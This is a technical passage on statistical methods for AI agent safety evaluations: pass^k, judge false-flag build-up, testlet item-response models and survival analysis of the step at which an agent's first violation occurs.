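In safety tests, "success" usually means a safe run, and pass^k is then the useful measure. In the running example, 36 of the 40 scenarios had five safe runs, so pass^5 is 90%. Pass@5 is 100% because every scenario had at least two safe runs, but it would count a scenario as a success even if four of its five runs were unsafe. If success instead means that an attack worked, pass@k is the chance that an attacker with k tries succeeds at least once.

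In the running example, 95% of all runs were safe. Raising this average to the power k gives 0.95⁵, or about 77%. This is lower than the 90% because the calculation assumes that every scenario carries the same risk.

Suppose an agent is always safe in one scenario and safe half the time in another, so its average safety rate is 75%. The chance of four safe runs in a row is 100% in the first scenario and 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, in the second, so pass^4 is the average of the two, 53%. Raising the average safety rate to the fourth power gives only 0.75⁴, or 32%. If p is the chance of a safe run in a given scenario, the average of p^k exceeds the average p raised to k whenever scenarios differ in risk and k is greater than 1. As with steps within an episode, this happens because the failures are concentrated in a few places.

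In practice, the gap can be very large. Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of runs and had a pass^20 of 47.53%, meaning it completed about 241 tasks in all 20 runs. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%, and it would probably not have completed any task in all 20 runs. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.37% of runs, about nine points lower, but its pass^20 was 17.60%. These rates measure task success, but the same arithmetic applies to safety.

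The formulas require k independent runs of the same scenario. Li and colleagues therefore reset the environment before each attempt, so that no run inherits database changes from another. In an example from *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a coding agent makes one submission, which passes four of ten unit tests. An analyst who wrongly enters the ten tests as ten attempts gets a pass@5 of 97.6%, although the agent's only attempt failed. Entering the 25 steps of an episode as 25 runs would be the same mistake.

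### When the judge is wrong

A judge's errors can build up over an episode. Suppose a judge labels each step separately and wrongly flags 1% of safe steps, and a single flag is enough to score the episode as unsafe. If the errors are independent, the product rule implies that about 22% of clean 25-step episodes get at least one false flag.

In the running example, that would add about 42 falsely flagged episodes to the ten with real violations. The evaluator would report an unsafe rate of 26% instead of 5%, and four out of five flagged episodes would be clean. With 250 steps per episode, the judge would wrongly flag 92% of clean episodes. To keep that share at 1% for 25-step episodes, the judge could wrongly flag only about one safe step in 2,500.

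If the judge's errors cluster, they affect fewer clean episodes. For example, a judge that misunderstands one file may flag every step that uses it, putting many errors in the same episode. The any-flag rule also makes episodes with several real violations easier to catch. A judge that independently misses half of all violations would catch 97% of episodes with five violations, but only 50% of episodes with one.

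Judging the whole trajectory avoids this build-up because the judge makes only one decision per episode, but that decision can still be unreliable. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests judges, not agents, on 1,000 synthetic trajectories. Of these, 497 are unsafe by design, so their share doesn't measure how often real agents misbehave. GPT-5.4 caught 87.1% of the unsafe trajectories, but its published precision implies that it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones.

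With those error rates, an evaluator testing an agent that misbehaves in 5% of episodes would report about 42%. If the agent's true rate doubled to 10%, the reported rate would rise only to about 44%. The error rates would probably differ in an ordinary test, because many of the safe trajectories in *ATBench* contain an attack that the agent resisted, which makes them easy to mistake for unsafe ones. An evaluator should therefore measure the judge's errors on episodes from the test itself.

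*AgentDoG* reports results that seem to favour whole-trajectory judging. On an earlier 500-case version of the same benchmark, its best model read complete trajectories and reached 92.8% accuracy, catching 95.6% of the unsafe ones. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier whose context window is too small for whole trajectories, judged each exchange separately, and a single flag marked the whole trajectory unsafe. It caught only about 3% of the unsafe trajectories and raised very few false alarms, so its problem was missed detections rather than the build-up of false alarms described above.

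The two methods were tested with different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method. ShieldGemma was built to judge text rather than the actions of agents, while *AgentDoG*'s models were trained on trajectories generated in the same way as the benchmark's, although with different tools. On the 1,000-case version of the benchmark, the same *AgentDoG* model was only 64.0% accurate and flagged about 60% of safe trajectories.

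Mohammadi made a fairer comparison by giving the same 14-billion-parameter model different information and instructions. When the model read only the user's request and the agent's final reply, it flagged 33 of 100 clean runs. When it read the whole run and had to check each step before giving one verdict, it flagged none of the clean runs and caught 86% of the faulty ones. Checking individual steps need not produce many false alarms if the judge sees the full context and gives a single verdict. However, the runs were only about six steps long, and a smaller model with the same instructions flagged all 100 clean runs.

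Even if a judge raises no false alarms in 100 clean runs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. Mohammadi calculates that if 5% of runs were faulty, between 55% and 100% of the judge's flags would be correct, depending on where the true rate falls between 0% and 3.6%.

People also disagree about whole episodes. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, pairs of annotators labelled 160 four-turn trajectories and gave the same label to 80.0% of them. The judge, GPT-5.4, agreed with individual annotators 78.1% of the time. When both annotators agreed, it matched their label 85.2% of the time. Some of the judge's apparent errors may therefore be cases where the rules give no clear answer.

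### One label or many

One objection to giving each episode a single label is that a label such as "unsafe" doesn't show how many rules the agent broke or when. Reducing 5,000 recorded steps to 200 labels may also seem wasteful, since fewer data points usually mean less power to detect a difference between agents.

When violations are rare, recording only whether each episode contained one loses little power. Suppose the steps are independent and each has a 1% risk of a violation. With 200 episodes of 25 steps, an analyst who uses every step can estimate that risk with a standard error of 0.141 percentage points. An analyst who has only the episode labels can estimate it with a standard error of 0.150 points. The labels therefore retain 88% of the information, because few episodes have more than one violation.

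If the risk per step is 10%, 93% of episodes contain a violation, so most episodes get the same label. The labels then keep only about 21% of the information, and the analyst would need almost five times as many episodes for the same precision. When violations cluster, as in the running example, the extra steps add less information than their number suggests.

A stronger argument for the episode label is that harm is often better counted by episode than by step. If an agent leaks a customer list at step 4, the other nine safe steps do not reduce the harm to customers, and a second leak of the same list may add little to it.

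Some harms do add up, though. An agent that sends 20 insulting emails does more damage than an agent that sends one, and an agent that deletes files does more harm with each file. The evaluator should then report the number of violations per episode, or their total severity, alongside the episode rate. Reporting both is also justified when nearly every episode is unsafe, because the episode rate then cannot show whether an update has improved the agent. Developers also need step-level results to find out what went wrong. In their survey, Qi and colleagues recommend measuring both outcomes and the process that led to them.

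Evaluators who report several scores should choose the main one before running the test. Otherwise they could pick whichever of the five rules makes the agent look best, and the complaints episode would count as safe under two of them. Any step-level figure also needs an error bar that allows for clustering. If the evaluators keep the step labels, other researchers can apply a different rule later. They can't do this with *ATBench*, which has one safety verdict per trajectory and no step labels.

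## Testlet models for steps that share an episode

Giving each episode a single label avoids the dependence between steps but discards the information in individual steps. Educational testers faced the same choice decades ago, because a student's answers to five questions about one reading passage are not five independent pieces of evidence about how well the student reads. They developed testlet models, which keep every answer but account for the correlation between answers about the same passage. Steps in an episode can be correlated in the same way because they share the same instructions and files, and often the same misunderstanding.

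### Ability, difficulty and local independence

Item response theory models the chance that a particular person answers a particular question, or item, correctly. It places the person's ability, θ, and the item's difficulty, b, on the same scale:

logit P = a(θ − b)

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(P/(1 − P)). A person whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of a correct answer. The discrimination, a, determines how quickly that chance changes as ability moves away from difficulty. A person whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance if a = 1 and an 88% chance if a = 2. If every item has the same discrimination, the model is called the Rasch model, which has fewer parameters to estimate.

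In a safety test, P can be the chance of a violation at a step and θ the agent's propensity to commit violations. A high b then means that few agents commit violations at that step.

The theory assumes local independence, meaning that a person's answers are independent once θ is fixed. Answers can still correlate across a group of people, because more able people get more items right. A test of one agent has no such differences in ability, so any correlation between its steps that their difficulties don't explain is local dependence. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that the assumption can fail even for a language model with no memory of earlier questions, because two questions may depend on a shared factor other than ability. For an agent, it can also fail because the agent remembers its earlier steps.

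### Reading passages and overstated reliability

The word "testlet" comes from *CATs, Testlets, and Test Construction* (Wainer and Kiely, 1986), a report that became a journal article in 1987. A testlet is a bundle of items that a test presents together. Wainer and Kiely were concerned with adaptive tests, in which a computer chooses each question based on the previous answers. Such a test can accidentally place a question right after one that gives away its answer. Fixed bundles let test writers check the order in advance.

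Test designers can remove the dependence by asking only one question per passage. *What's a Testlet and Why Do We Need Them?* (Wainer, Bradlow and Wang, 2007) describes how the US military did this when it made its aptitude test adaptive. Passages of about 300 words with five questions were replaced by passages of about 120 words with one question. Scores on the new section correlated only 0.38 with scores on the old one, compared with a median of 0.72 for the other sections. The change solved the statistical problem but altered what the section measured. An evaluator who keeps one step from each episode takes a similar risk, because a single step cannot show how an agent behaves over a long task.

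Ignoring the bundles makes a test look more reliable than it is. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between the people tested. Sireci, Thissen and Wainer (1991), in *On the Reliability of Testlet-Based Tests*, recalculated reliability for two reading tests with four testlets each and found that the traditional figures were "substantial overestimates".

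An invented test with the same layout, four passages with ten questions each, shows how large the error can be. In a single answer, general ability contributes a variance of 1, the student's affinity for the passage contributes 0.5, and everything else contributes 8. The average of a student's 40 answers then has a variance of 1 + 0.5/4 + 8/40, or 1.325. Ability accounts for 1 of that, so the reliability is 0.75. The usual formula, Cronbach's alpha, gives 0.84 because it counts agreement between answers on the same passage as general ability. The standard error based on that figure is about a fifth too small.

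Bradlow, Wainer and Wang (1999), in *A Bayesian Random Effects Model for Testlets*, point out that an adaptive test that stops once its standard error is small enough will stop too early if that standard error doesn't account for testlets. An evaluator who adds steps until an agent's error bar looks narrow would stop too early for the same reason. They applied both the standard model and one that allows for testlets to data from the SAT, the US college admissions test. In simulations, the error in the standard model's precision depended on how much the testlet effects varied and on the design of the testlets.

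Items with a common source do not always have testlet effects. Wang, Bradlow and Wainer (2002), in *A General Bayesian Model for Testlets*, found significant effects in a North Carolina test of computer skills but none in a test of spoken English, so analysts have to estimate the size of the effect from the data.

### Three ways to treat a testlet

An analyst can add up the answers to a passage and treat the total as one item with several grades. In a common version, each grade k has its own difficulty, b_k:

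logit P(score ≥ k) = a(θ − b_k)

An agent's episode could be scored as a whole, by the number of violations or the severity of the worst one. Wainer and colleagues support this approach by citing a theorem by Rosenbaum (1988), which shows that a single ability can be enough to explain the scores of whole testlets even if the items within each testlet are dependent. The analyst doesn't have to assume why the steps of an episode resemble each other, but can't tell from the score which steps went wrong.

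The model that Bradlow and colleagues proposed keeps the individual answers and adds an effect for each combination of person and testlet:

logit P = a(θ − b − γ)

The effect, γ, is the same for every item in the testlet. It usually comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance that the analyst estimates. If the variance is zero, the model reduces to the ordinary one. If P is the chance of a violation, a negative γ means the episode is riskier than expected from the agent's propensity and the scenario's difficulty.

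In a bifactor model, the shared effect can matter more for some items than for others:

logit P = a₁θ + a₂γ + c

Here c sets the overall difficulty of the item, and a₁ and a₂ are separate slopes for the general trait and the testlet. The testlet slope lets an episode affect some steps more than others. For instance, an agent that has misread a file may be more likely to go wrong when it edits that file than when it sends a calendar invitation. The testlet model is the special case in which a₂ is proportional to a₁. The extra slopes require more data and may not improve the fit by much. In *Model Selection for Equating Testlet-Based Tests in the NEAT Design*, He, Li and colleagues (2012) fitted the bifactor model and a comparable testlet model to two forms of a state reading test, with 45 and 47 questions. The bifactor model fitted only slightly better.

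### A worked example

Consider an agent whose episodes have ten steps, with θ − b = −3 and a = 1 at every step. In half of the episodes γ is +2, and in the other half it is −2.

When γ is +2, the logit is −5, so each step has a 0.7% risk and 6.5% of episodes contain a violation. When γ is −2, the logit is −1, so each step has a 26.9% risk and 95.6% of episodes contain a violation. Averaged over both halves, the episode rate is 51%. Applying the product rule to the average step risk of 13.8% would give an episode rate of 77%.

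An analyst who has fitted the right model can still underestimate the episode rate by setting γ to its average of zero. This gives a step risk of 4.7% and an episode rate of 38%. The true episode rate is higher because risky episodes raise the average risk more than safe ones lower it. The analyst has to calculate the episode rate for each value of γ and then average the results.

He et al. cite earlier work that treats variances of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.5 for γ as small to large testlet effects. These variances are applied to the same ten steps in the table, where the effects in the second to fourth rows are normally distributed.

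| Variance of γ | Average step risk | Episode rate | Product rule's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 38% | 38% |
| 0.2 (small) | 5.2% | 40% | 41% |
| 0.9 | 6.7% | 42% | 50% |
| 1.5 (large) | 8.0% | 44% | 57% |
| 4 (γ is +2 or −2) | 13.8% | 51% | 77% |

A small testlet effect hardly matters here, but one considered large in a reading test produces an error of 13 percentage points. Testlet effects may well be larger for agents than for students, because an agent that refuses at the start has almost no risk for the rest of the episode.

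### Checking for leftover correlation

Yen's Q3, a 1984 statistic, measures how much two items still correlate after the model has accounted for ability. The analyst fits the model, calculates each person's expected score on every item, and subtracts it from the actual score. Q3 is the correlation, across people, between these differences for two items.

Even when local independence holds, Q3 averages about −1/(n − 1) for a test of n items. That is −0.02 for 45 items but −0.11 for ten, so analysts often subtract the average Q3 before they interpret individual values. Many then look more closely at pairs above 0.2, using the threshold as a prompt to inspect the items rather than as a formal test. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which tests a new questionnaire, flagged two pairs, at 0.24 and −0.23. It dismissed the second after considering the content of the questions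 and the negative sign.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) calculated Q3 for language model benchmarks. Adjusted Q3 exceeded 0.2 for about 1% of item pairs in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and for 0.2% in GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. These benchmarks consist of separate questions, so their low values are not evidence that Q3 would also be low for steps within an episode.

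With a single agent, the runs can take the place of the people. The analyst subtracts the expected risk from each step's result and correlates pairs of steps across runs. The way the correlation changes with the distance between steps helps distinguish heterogeneity from state dependence. It stays at 0.19 for the first hypothetical agent (heterogeneity), but for the second (state dependence) it falls from 0.19 for neighbouring steps to 0.04 for steps two apart and below 0.01 for steps three apart.

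This is difficult when violations are rare. If 200 runs have a 1% risk at each step, only about two runs have a violation at step 7 and two at step 8, so the correlation between those two steps is mostly noise. Pooling all pairs of steps that are the same distance apart reduces the noise. Q3 also examines only two items at a time. *Markov Network for Modeling Local Item Dependence* (2017) notes that pairwise checks test only a weak form of local independence, so they can miss dependence that involves three or more steps together.

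### When the order matters

A shared effect does not account for the order of the steps. If all steps have the same difficulty, the testlet model gives an episode with violations at steps 3, 4 and 5 the same probability as one with violations at steps 2, 6 and 10. This may be a reasonable simplification for questions about a reading passage, but it leaves out a main source of dependence between an agent's steps. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes how an agent's error at one step becomes part of the context that it treats as true at the next.

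Agents' records contain stretches of repeated behaviour. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that, in tests of two models on hacking challenges, at least three identical tool calls in a row occurred in 28.9% of one model's runs and 12.4% of the other's. The steps in some of these loops may share a cause, such as a task that is too hard for the agent, but a statistical model that ignores the order of steps cannot represent the repetition as a loop.

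A model that ignores the order of steps can fit the data well and still be badly wrong about longer tasks. The second hypothetical agent has no inherently risky episodes, only a higher risk right after a violation. Suppose an analyst models its violations by giving each episode its own constant risk, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. If the analyst matches the mean and variance of the number of violations in 25 steps, the model gives an episode rate of 18.7%, close to the true rate of 18.5%. For 250 steps, the model predicts 60%, but the true rate is 87%. The model attributes repeated violations to some episodes being much safer than others, so it predicts too many long episodes without a violation. A developer who relied on it would also wrongly conclude that blocking the first violation does not reduce risk in the rest of the episode.

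Adding the previous result to the testlet model addresses this:

logit P(y_t = 1) = θ − b_t − γ + δ · y_(t−1)

Here y_t is 1 if step t is a violation and 0 otherwise, and δ is the change in the logit after a violation. For the second agent, δ is 3.4, so a violation multiplies the odds of another at the next step by about 31. An analyst who leaves out γ would attribute lasting differences between episodes to δ, which is the problem Heckman described. It is hard to estimate both δ and γ when violations are few and episodes are short.

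*Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing* (2013) mentions two psychometric models in which one response affects later ones. Jannarone (1986) introduced a Markov structure, in which the chance of a response depends on recent ones, and Andrich and Kreiner (2010) modified the Rasch model so that the chance of a correct answer depends on the answer to an earlier item. The 2013 paper instead uses shared effects, one for each day and one for each test taken that day. A similar design could separate the effects of a scenario from those of a single run.

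Hoskens and De Boeck (1997) used a different kind of model, which the statistical overview *Item Response Theory* (2021) classifies as a Markov random field. Besides a term for each item, such a model has terms for pairs of items that make a joint result more or less likely. The pair terms have no direction, so they cannot distinguish an effect of step 3 on step 4 from the reverse. That is a drawback for agents, whose steps have a known order. The number of pairs also grows quickly, reaching 300 for 25 steps. The overview describes a newer method that keeps only the pairs the data support and does not require the analyst to know the structure in advance.

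*Bayesian Modeling of Local Item Dependence in IRT Testlet Data Using Antedependence Models* (February 2026) applies a third kind of model to testlets, in which each response can depend on one or more of those just before it. The strength of that dependence can change along the sequence, so the model would suit an agent that recovers easily from an early mistake but not from a late one.

### From students to agents

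The natural way to apply a testlet model to agentic tests is to treat the agent as the examinee, each step as an item, and each episode as a testlet. Each of these correspondences raises a difficulty that school tests do not have.

A safety test may have eight models or only one, far fewer than the many thousands of examinees in a large school test. With one model, the data determine θ − b but not θ and b separately, so an evaluator cannot tell whether the agent is safe or the scenario is easy. With eight models that each attempt a scenario once, the evaluator has only eight episodes from which to estimate the scenario's difficulty, and little chance of estimating its discrimination as well.

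*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) obtained a larger sample by treating 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, as 166 test takers. Many of these share a language model or a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and runs its cycle of actions. The study therefore splits ability into a part for the model, a part for the scaffold and a part for the specific pairing of the two. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) adds only the model and scaffold parts, and predicts results on coding benchmarks about as well as a statistical model that gives every agent a separate ability. A safety evaluator could use the same approach to predict the risk of an untested pairing. However, the specific pairing may matter more for safety than for coding, for example if one scaffold asks for confirmation before deleting anything.

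#### Steps that differ between runs

Every student who receives a testlet answers the same items in the same order, but an agent's steps can differ between episodes. Step 7 may be a search in one episode and a payment in the next, so it has no fixed difficulty.

The evaluator could use one average difficulty for all steps in a scenario, but this mixes harmless searches with payments. A better option may be to let the difficulty b depend on the type of action, such as reading, writing or sending. The model then estimates the risk of a payment given that the agent makes one, but not how often the agent makes payments. An agent that makes fewer payments could be safer overall even if each payment is no safer. The evaluator could also build fixed decision points into the scenario, such as an approval form that every run must reach, and use those as the items. These items are comparable across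 runs, but they miss whatever happens elsewhere in the run.

#### Episodes of different lengths

Students who run out of time leave the last questions blank. *A Doubly Latent Space Joint Model for Local Item and Person Dependence* (2016) explains that this creates local dependence by itself, because a student who doesn't reach one question won't reach the later ones. Filling in an agent's missing steps as "safe" after a refusal would also create local dependence.

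Missing steps can safely be left out if the reason for stopping depends only on what the record already shows. This holds for a test that always stops at the first violation, as long as the rest of the model is right. It fails when an agent stops because it has become suspicious, since suspicion affects both its risk of a violation and its decision to stop. In the hacking challenges reported by Seah and colleagues, failed runs averaged 133 messages and successful runs averaged 28 under the standard settings. Failed runs would therefore supply most of the data for a model of individual steps, unless it also modelled run length.

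#### What repeated runs add

A student normally takes a test once, so γ combines a lasting affinity for a passage with a lapse of attention on the day. An evaluator can run the same agent on the same scenario many times and separate the two:

logit P = θ_i − b_s − γ_is − η_isr

Here θ_i is the propensity of agent i, b_s is the difficulty of scenario s across agents, γ_is is the effect of scenario s on agent i that persists across runs, and η_isr is the effect specific to run r. With only one run per scenario, γ_is and η_isr cannot be separated. In the running example, two steps have a correlation of 0.158 if they come from the same episode and 0.071 if they come from different episodes of the same scenario. A little under half of the clustering therefore comes from the scenario and the rest from the individual run. Separating b_s from γ_is would require more than one agent.

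NIST gives an example of why this separation is useful. A group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one on simple tables and one on logical fallacies. On the table task, the models answered each question consistently but did better on some questions than on others. On the fallacy task, scores varied less between questions and more between attempts at the same question. In a safety test, a developer who saw the first pattern would have reason to look at particular scenarios, while the second pattern would suggest that any scenario can go wrong occasionally.

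### Uses so far

No published study appears to fit a testlet model to the individual steps of agentic safety episodes. Existing studies either treat whole answers or whole runs as the smallest unit, or deal with something other than safety.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses item response theory to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of items in safety benchmarks, and recovers the benchmarks' scores and rankings from a small fraction of the items. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the theory for a similar purpose. Among studies of agents, *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) comes closest to modelling steps. It adds trajectory information to an item response model, but it covers coding agents on four versions of SWE-bench rather than safety tests.

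#### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of hierarchical models for AI evaluations that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has developed. These models estimate the results for tasks, benchmarks and language models together. They use partial pooling, which moves each estimate part of the way towards the average of its group, and further if the estimate is based on little data. This makes estimates from small samples less erratic.

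One application used 165 tasks from GAIA, with ten runs per task and setting. On most tasks, the agents either succeeded every time or failed every time. A plain binomial model has trouble with so many extreme results. Luettgau and colleagues therefore used a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own success rate:

successes ~ Binomial(n, q), with q ~ Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ)

Here n is the number of runs, q is the task's success rate, and p is the expected rate given the model, the difficulty level and other factors. The parameter φ measures how close q tends to be to p. With p held fixed, the intraclass correlation between runs of the same task is 1/(φ + 1). A φ of 9 gives a correlation of 0.1, while a φ of 1 gives 0.5 and success rates that tend toward 0 or 1.

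An evaluator could apply the same formula to steps within episodes, but would have to check that the shape of its distribution fits the data. In the running example, a beta-binomial model that matches the step rate and the correlation within episodes gives an episode rate of 9%. That is much closer than the product rule's 22%, but still almost twice the actual 5%, because the model predicts many episodes with only one or two violations instead of five.

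Luettgau and colleagues also propose concluding that two models perform equally well if one model's interval lies entirely within the other's. This rule is risky for safety tests because an agent with only a few runs may have an interval wide enough to contain almost any other agent's, including that of a much safer one.

#### The joint government exercise

Seah and colleagues describe an exercise involving government AI institutes and offices from Singapore, the United Kingdom and several other members of an international network. In the cybersecurity part, two open models attempted 40 professional-level hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from the Intercode benchmark, with ten runs per task. The analysts compared several HiBayES models. The best was a beta-binomial model with tasks nested within benchmarks, and adding a level for the domain made the fit slightly worse.

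The choice of benchmark affected success the most. A higher temperature lowered the success rate of one of the two models. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect. Results were less extreme on Intercode than on GAIA. One model succeeded in some runs and failed in others on 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks, and the other on 45.

These results measure the ability to complete a hacking task, and each observation is a whole run. The exercise also had a safety part, which tested agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information but reported plain pass rates. It used 158 English tasks, translated into eight other languages. The versions of one task form a natural testlet because they share tools, files and a temptation. A hierarchical model could have estimated how much an agent's safety depends on the language and how much on the task.

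*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at ICML in 2026, compares such models with the cluster bootstrap. On an agentic benchmark, the estimated effect of reasoning changed only a quarter as much with the amount of data under the hierarchical model as under the bootstrap. This stability is useful when runs are expensive, but it does not prove that the estimates are accurate, because partial pooling stabilises estimates even when it pulls them towards the wrong value. For example, if one scenario is far more dangerous than the rest, pooling will make it look milder than it is.

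#### A testlet model for AI graders

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, did fit a testlet model to language models, in their role as graders of students' science answers. The 17 graders are the examinees, each student's answer is an item, and all answers to one question form a testlet:

logit P(grader i is correct on answer j) = θ_i − b_j + u_i,t(j)

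The effect u is how much better or worse a grader does on that question than expected from its general ability. Cong and colleagues gave all items the same discrimination, because a separate one for each answer would have added too many quantities to estimate. Adding the same amount to every θ and every b leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they fixed the scale by setting the average ability, the average difficulty, and each question's average testlet effect across graders to zero.

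As a check on the method, the model was fitted again to data simulated from the first fit. The new ability estimates had a correlation of at least 0.998 with the original ones, and the new difficulty estimates about 0.90. When the real graders were split into two groups, the difficulties estimated from each group had a correlation of 0.79. Seventeen graders as examinees were therefore enough to rank the graders, but the item difficulties were estimated less precisely. Most safety tests have fewer than seventeen examinees.

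The simulation shows that the procedure can recover quantities from data that follow the model, but it doesn't test whether real graders follow it. Comparing abilities between halves of the data is also a less demanding test than the correlation of 0.99 suggests, because Cong and colleagues split the answers within each question. Both halves therefore contain the same questions and the same testlet effects. Putting different questions in each half would show whether the abilities carry over to new questions.

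The model also penalizes large effects, which matters when adapting it to agents. Its penalty on testlet effects is equivalent to assuming in advance that their variance is 0.2, which educational researchers consider small. Cong and colleagues chose this value rather than estimating it. In a safety test, the same setting would shrink the estimated differences between episodes, which the model is meant to measure.

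## Time to the first violation

Survival analysis uses the order of the steps in an episode to estimate when the first violation is likely to occur. A testlet model mostly leaves out that order and treats the steps as a group. Medical researchers use survival analysis to study how long patients live after a treatment, and engineers use it to study how long machines run before they fail.

### Hazard and survival

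The hazard is the probability of a first violation at a step, given that the episode has had none so far. If V is the step of the first violation, the hazard at step t is:

h(t) = P(V = t | V ≥ t)

The survival curve, S(t), gives the share of episodes that still have no violation after step t:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The episode rate for a 25-step task is 1 − S(25). The formula applies the chain rule to single steps, so it holds under any dependence between them.

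The two hypothetical agents from the section on why steps depend on each other both commit violations at 1% of their steps, but their hazards differ. The first agent's hazard falls from 1% at step 1 to 0.14% at step 10, because its few risky episodes soon have their first violation and are then excluded. The second agent's hazard stays at about 0.8% from step 2 onwards. Combining the hazards across steps gives the correct episode rates of 5% and 18.5%. But the hazard doesn't cover anything after the first violation, so it can't show whether one violation leads to another.

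Calculating a hazard requires the number of episodes still free of violations at each step, which many reports leave out. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* analysed 170 unsafe episodes and found that the first unsafe act came within the first two turns in 93 of them (54.7%). This does not show that agents are most dangerous at the start, because a constant hazard could produce a similar share. If every episode had four turns, like those in its annotation study, a constant hazard of 9% per turn would put 55% of the first violations in the first two turns. The share would be above half because more episodes are still free of violations in the early turns.

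### A Kaplan-Meier estimate from five episodes

Suppose an evaluator runs five episodes with a limit of ten steps.

| Episode | Last step observed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | First violation |
| B | 5 | The server crashed |
| C | 8 | First violation |
| D | 10 | Step limit |
| E | 10 | Step limit |

Episodes B, D and E are censored, meaning that observation ended before a violation occurred. Counting B as safe gives an episode rate of 2/5, or 40%. Leaving it out gives 2/4, or 50%, but loses the information that B went five steps without a violation.

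The Kaplan-Meier estimate uses each episode for as long as it was under observation. At step 3, one of five episodes has a violation, so 4/5 survive. At step 8, only C, D and E are still running and one of them has a violation, so 2/3 survive. The estimate of S(10) is 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%, and the estimated episode rate is 47%. Five episodes are far too few for a reliable estimate.

The method assumes that censored episodes would have carried the same risk as those that continued. This is reasonable when a server crash or a step limit fixed in advance ends the episode, but not when the agent stops because it has become suspicious.

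*SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training models that handle text and images, uses Kaplan-Meier curves to estimate when the first unsafe reply in a conversation occurs. Its test conversations last between one and ten turns, so the shorter ones drop out of the calculation early. This does not bias the curve if short and long conversations have the same risk of an unsafe reply at each turn. If the long ones contain more attacks that build up slowly, the late part of the curve describes a different kind of conversation from the early part.

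### Hazard regression

A regression can show how the hazard depends on the model, the prompt or the scenario. The analyst makes one row for each step, up to and including the first violation, and fits:

logit h_i(t) = α_t + β · x_i

Here α_t is the baseline for step t, x_i contains the features of episode i, and β is their effect on the log-odds. The five episodes above would give 36 rows, two of them violations. Unlike in the naive analysis, treating steps as separate rows is valid here, because the probability of an episode's whole record is the product of its conditional probabilities, and every row is conditional on no earlier violation. The model still has to describe those probabilities correctly, and episodes from the same scenario still form a cluster.

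Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, used survival models to analyze 36,951 conversation turns. After answering academic questions correctly, nine language models received up to eight messages meant to change their answers. The event was the first wrong answer, so the study measured consistency under pressure rather than harm. For one family of survival models, Li and colleagues clustered the standard errors by conversation. Clustering by question would be better for claims about new questions, because all nine language models received the same 700 questions.

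### When a refusal or a finished task comes first

An agent that refuses at step 2 or finishes its task at step 9 will not commit a violation at step 15. Statisticians call such endings competing events. Treating them as ordinary censoring means estimating how many episodes would contain a violation if the agent never refused or finished, rather than how many actually do. This estimate also assumes that the episodes that ended this way were as risky as the rest.

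Suppose that at every step an agent has a 2% chance of a violation, an 8% chance of finishing safely and a 2% chance of refusing, and that each of these ends the episode. Over 25 steps, 16% of episodes end in a violation. A company that wants to know how often its tasks will go wrong needs this number. Kaplan-Meier with the other endings treated as censoring gives 1 − 0.98²⁵, or 40%, as the rate if episodes could end early only through a violation. Even for that hypothetical case, the 40% is doubtful. If the agent refuses mainly in the most dangerous episodes, preventing refusals would produce a rate above 40%.

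The quantity that gives 16% is the cumulative incidence. With v(t) as the hazard of a violation and h(t) as the total hazard of all endings, it is:

F(K) = Σ v(t) · (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(t − 1)), summed over t = 1 to K

The Aalen-Johansen estimator calculates this from data without assuming a shape for the hazards. If episode B had ended in a refusal at step 5 instead of a crash, step 3 would contribute 1/5 to the estimate. At step 8, 3/5 of the episodes would still be running and a third of those would have a violation, which would add another 1/5. The estimate would be 40% instead of 47%.

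A regression with competing events models all possible outcomes of a step together. *Split the Labor* (2026) uses this approach in another field to predict whether and when unresolved cases will succeed. Its model divides the probability in each period among success, failure and no result yet, and counts unresolved cases only as having had no result so far.

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, applies this framework to agents that exceed the limits set by their operators. If the hazards are constant, the cumulative incidence is:

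F(K) = (v/h) · [1 − (1 − h)^K]

With unlimited steps, the share of episodes that end in a violation is v/h. In Bouke's example, violations and completions are equally likely at each attempt. Within ten attempts, 9.2% of episodes contain a violation if both have a 1% chance, and 44.6% do if both have a 10% chance. An evaluator therefore cannot work out the risk from the ratio of violations to completions alone.

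The framework also shows why impossible tasks are dangerous. If the agent in the earlier example is given a task it can't complete, its chance of finishing at each step falls from 8% to zero. The violation hazard stays at 2% per step, but the share of episodes with a violation rises from 16% to 32% over 25 steps, and from 17% to 50% with unlimited steps.

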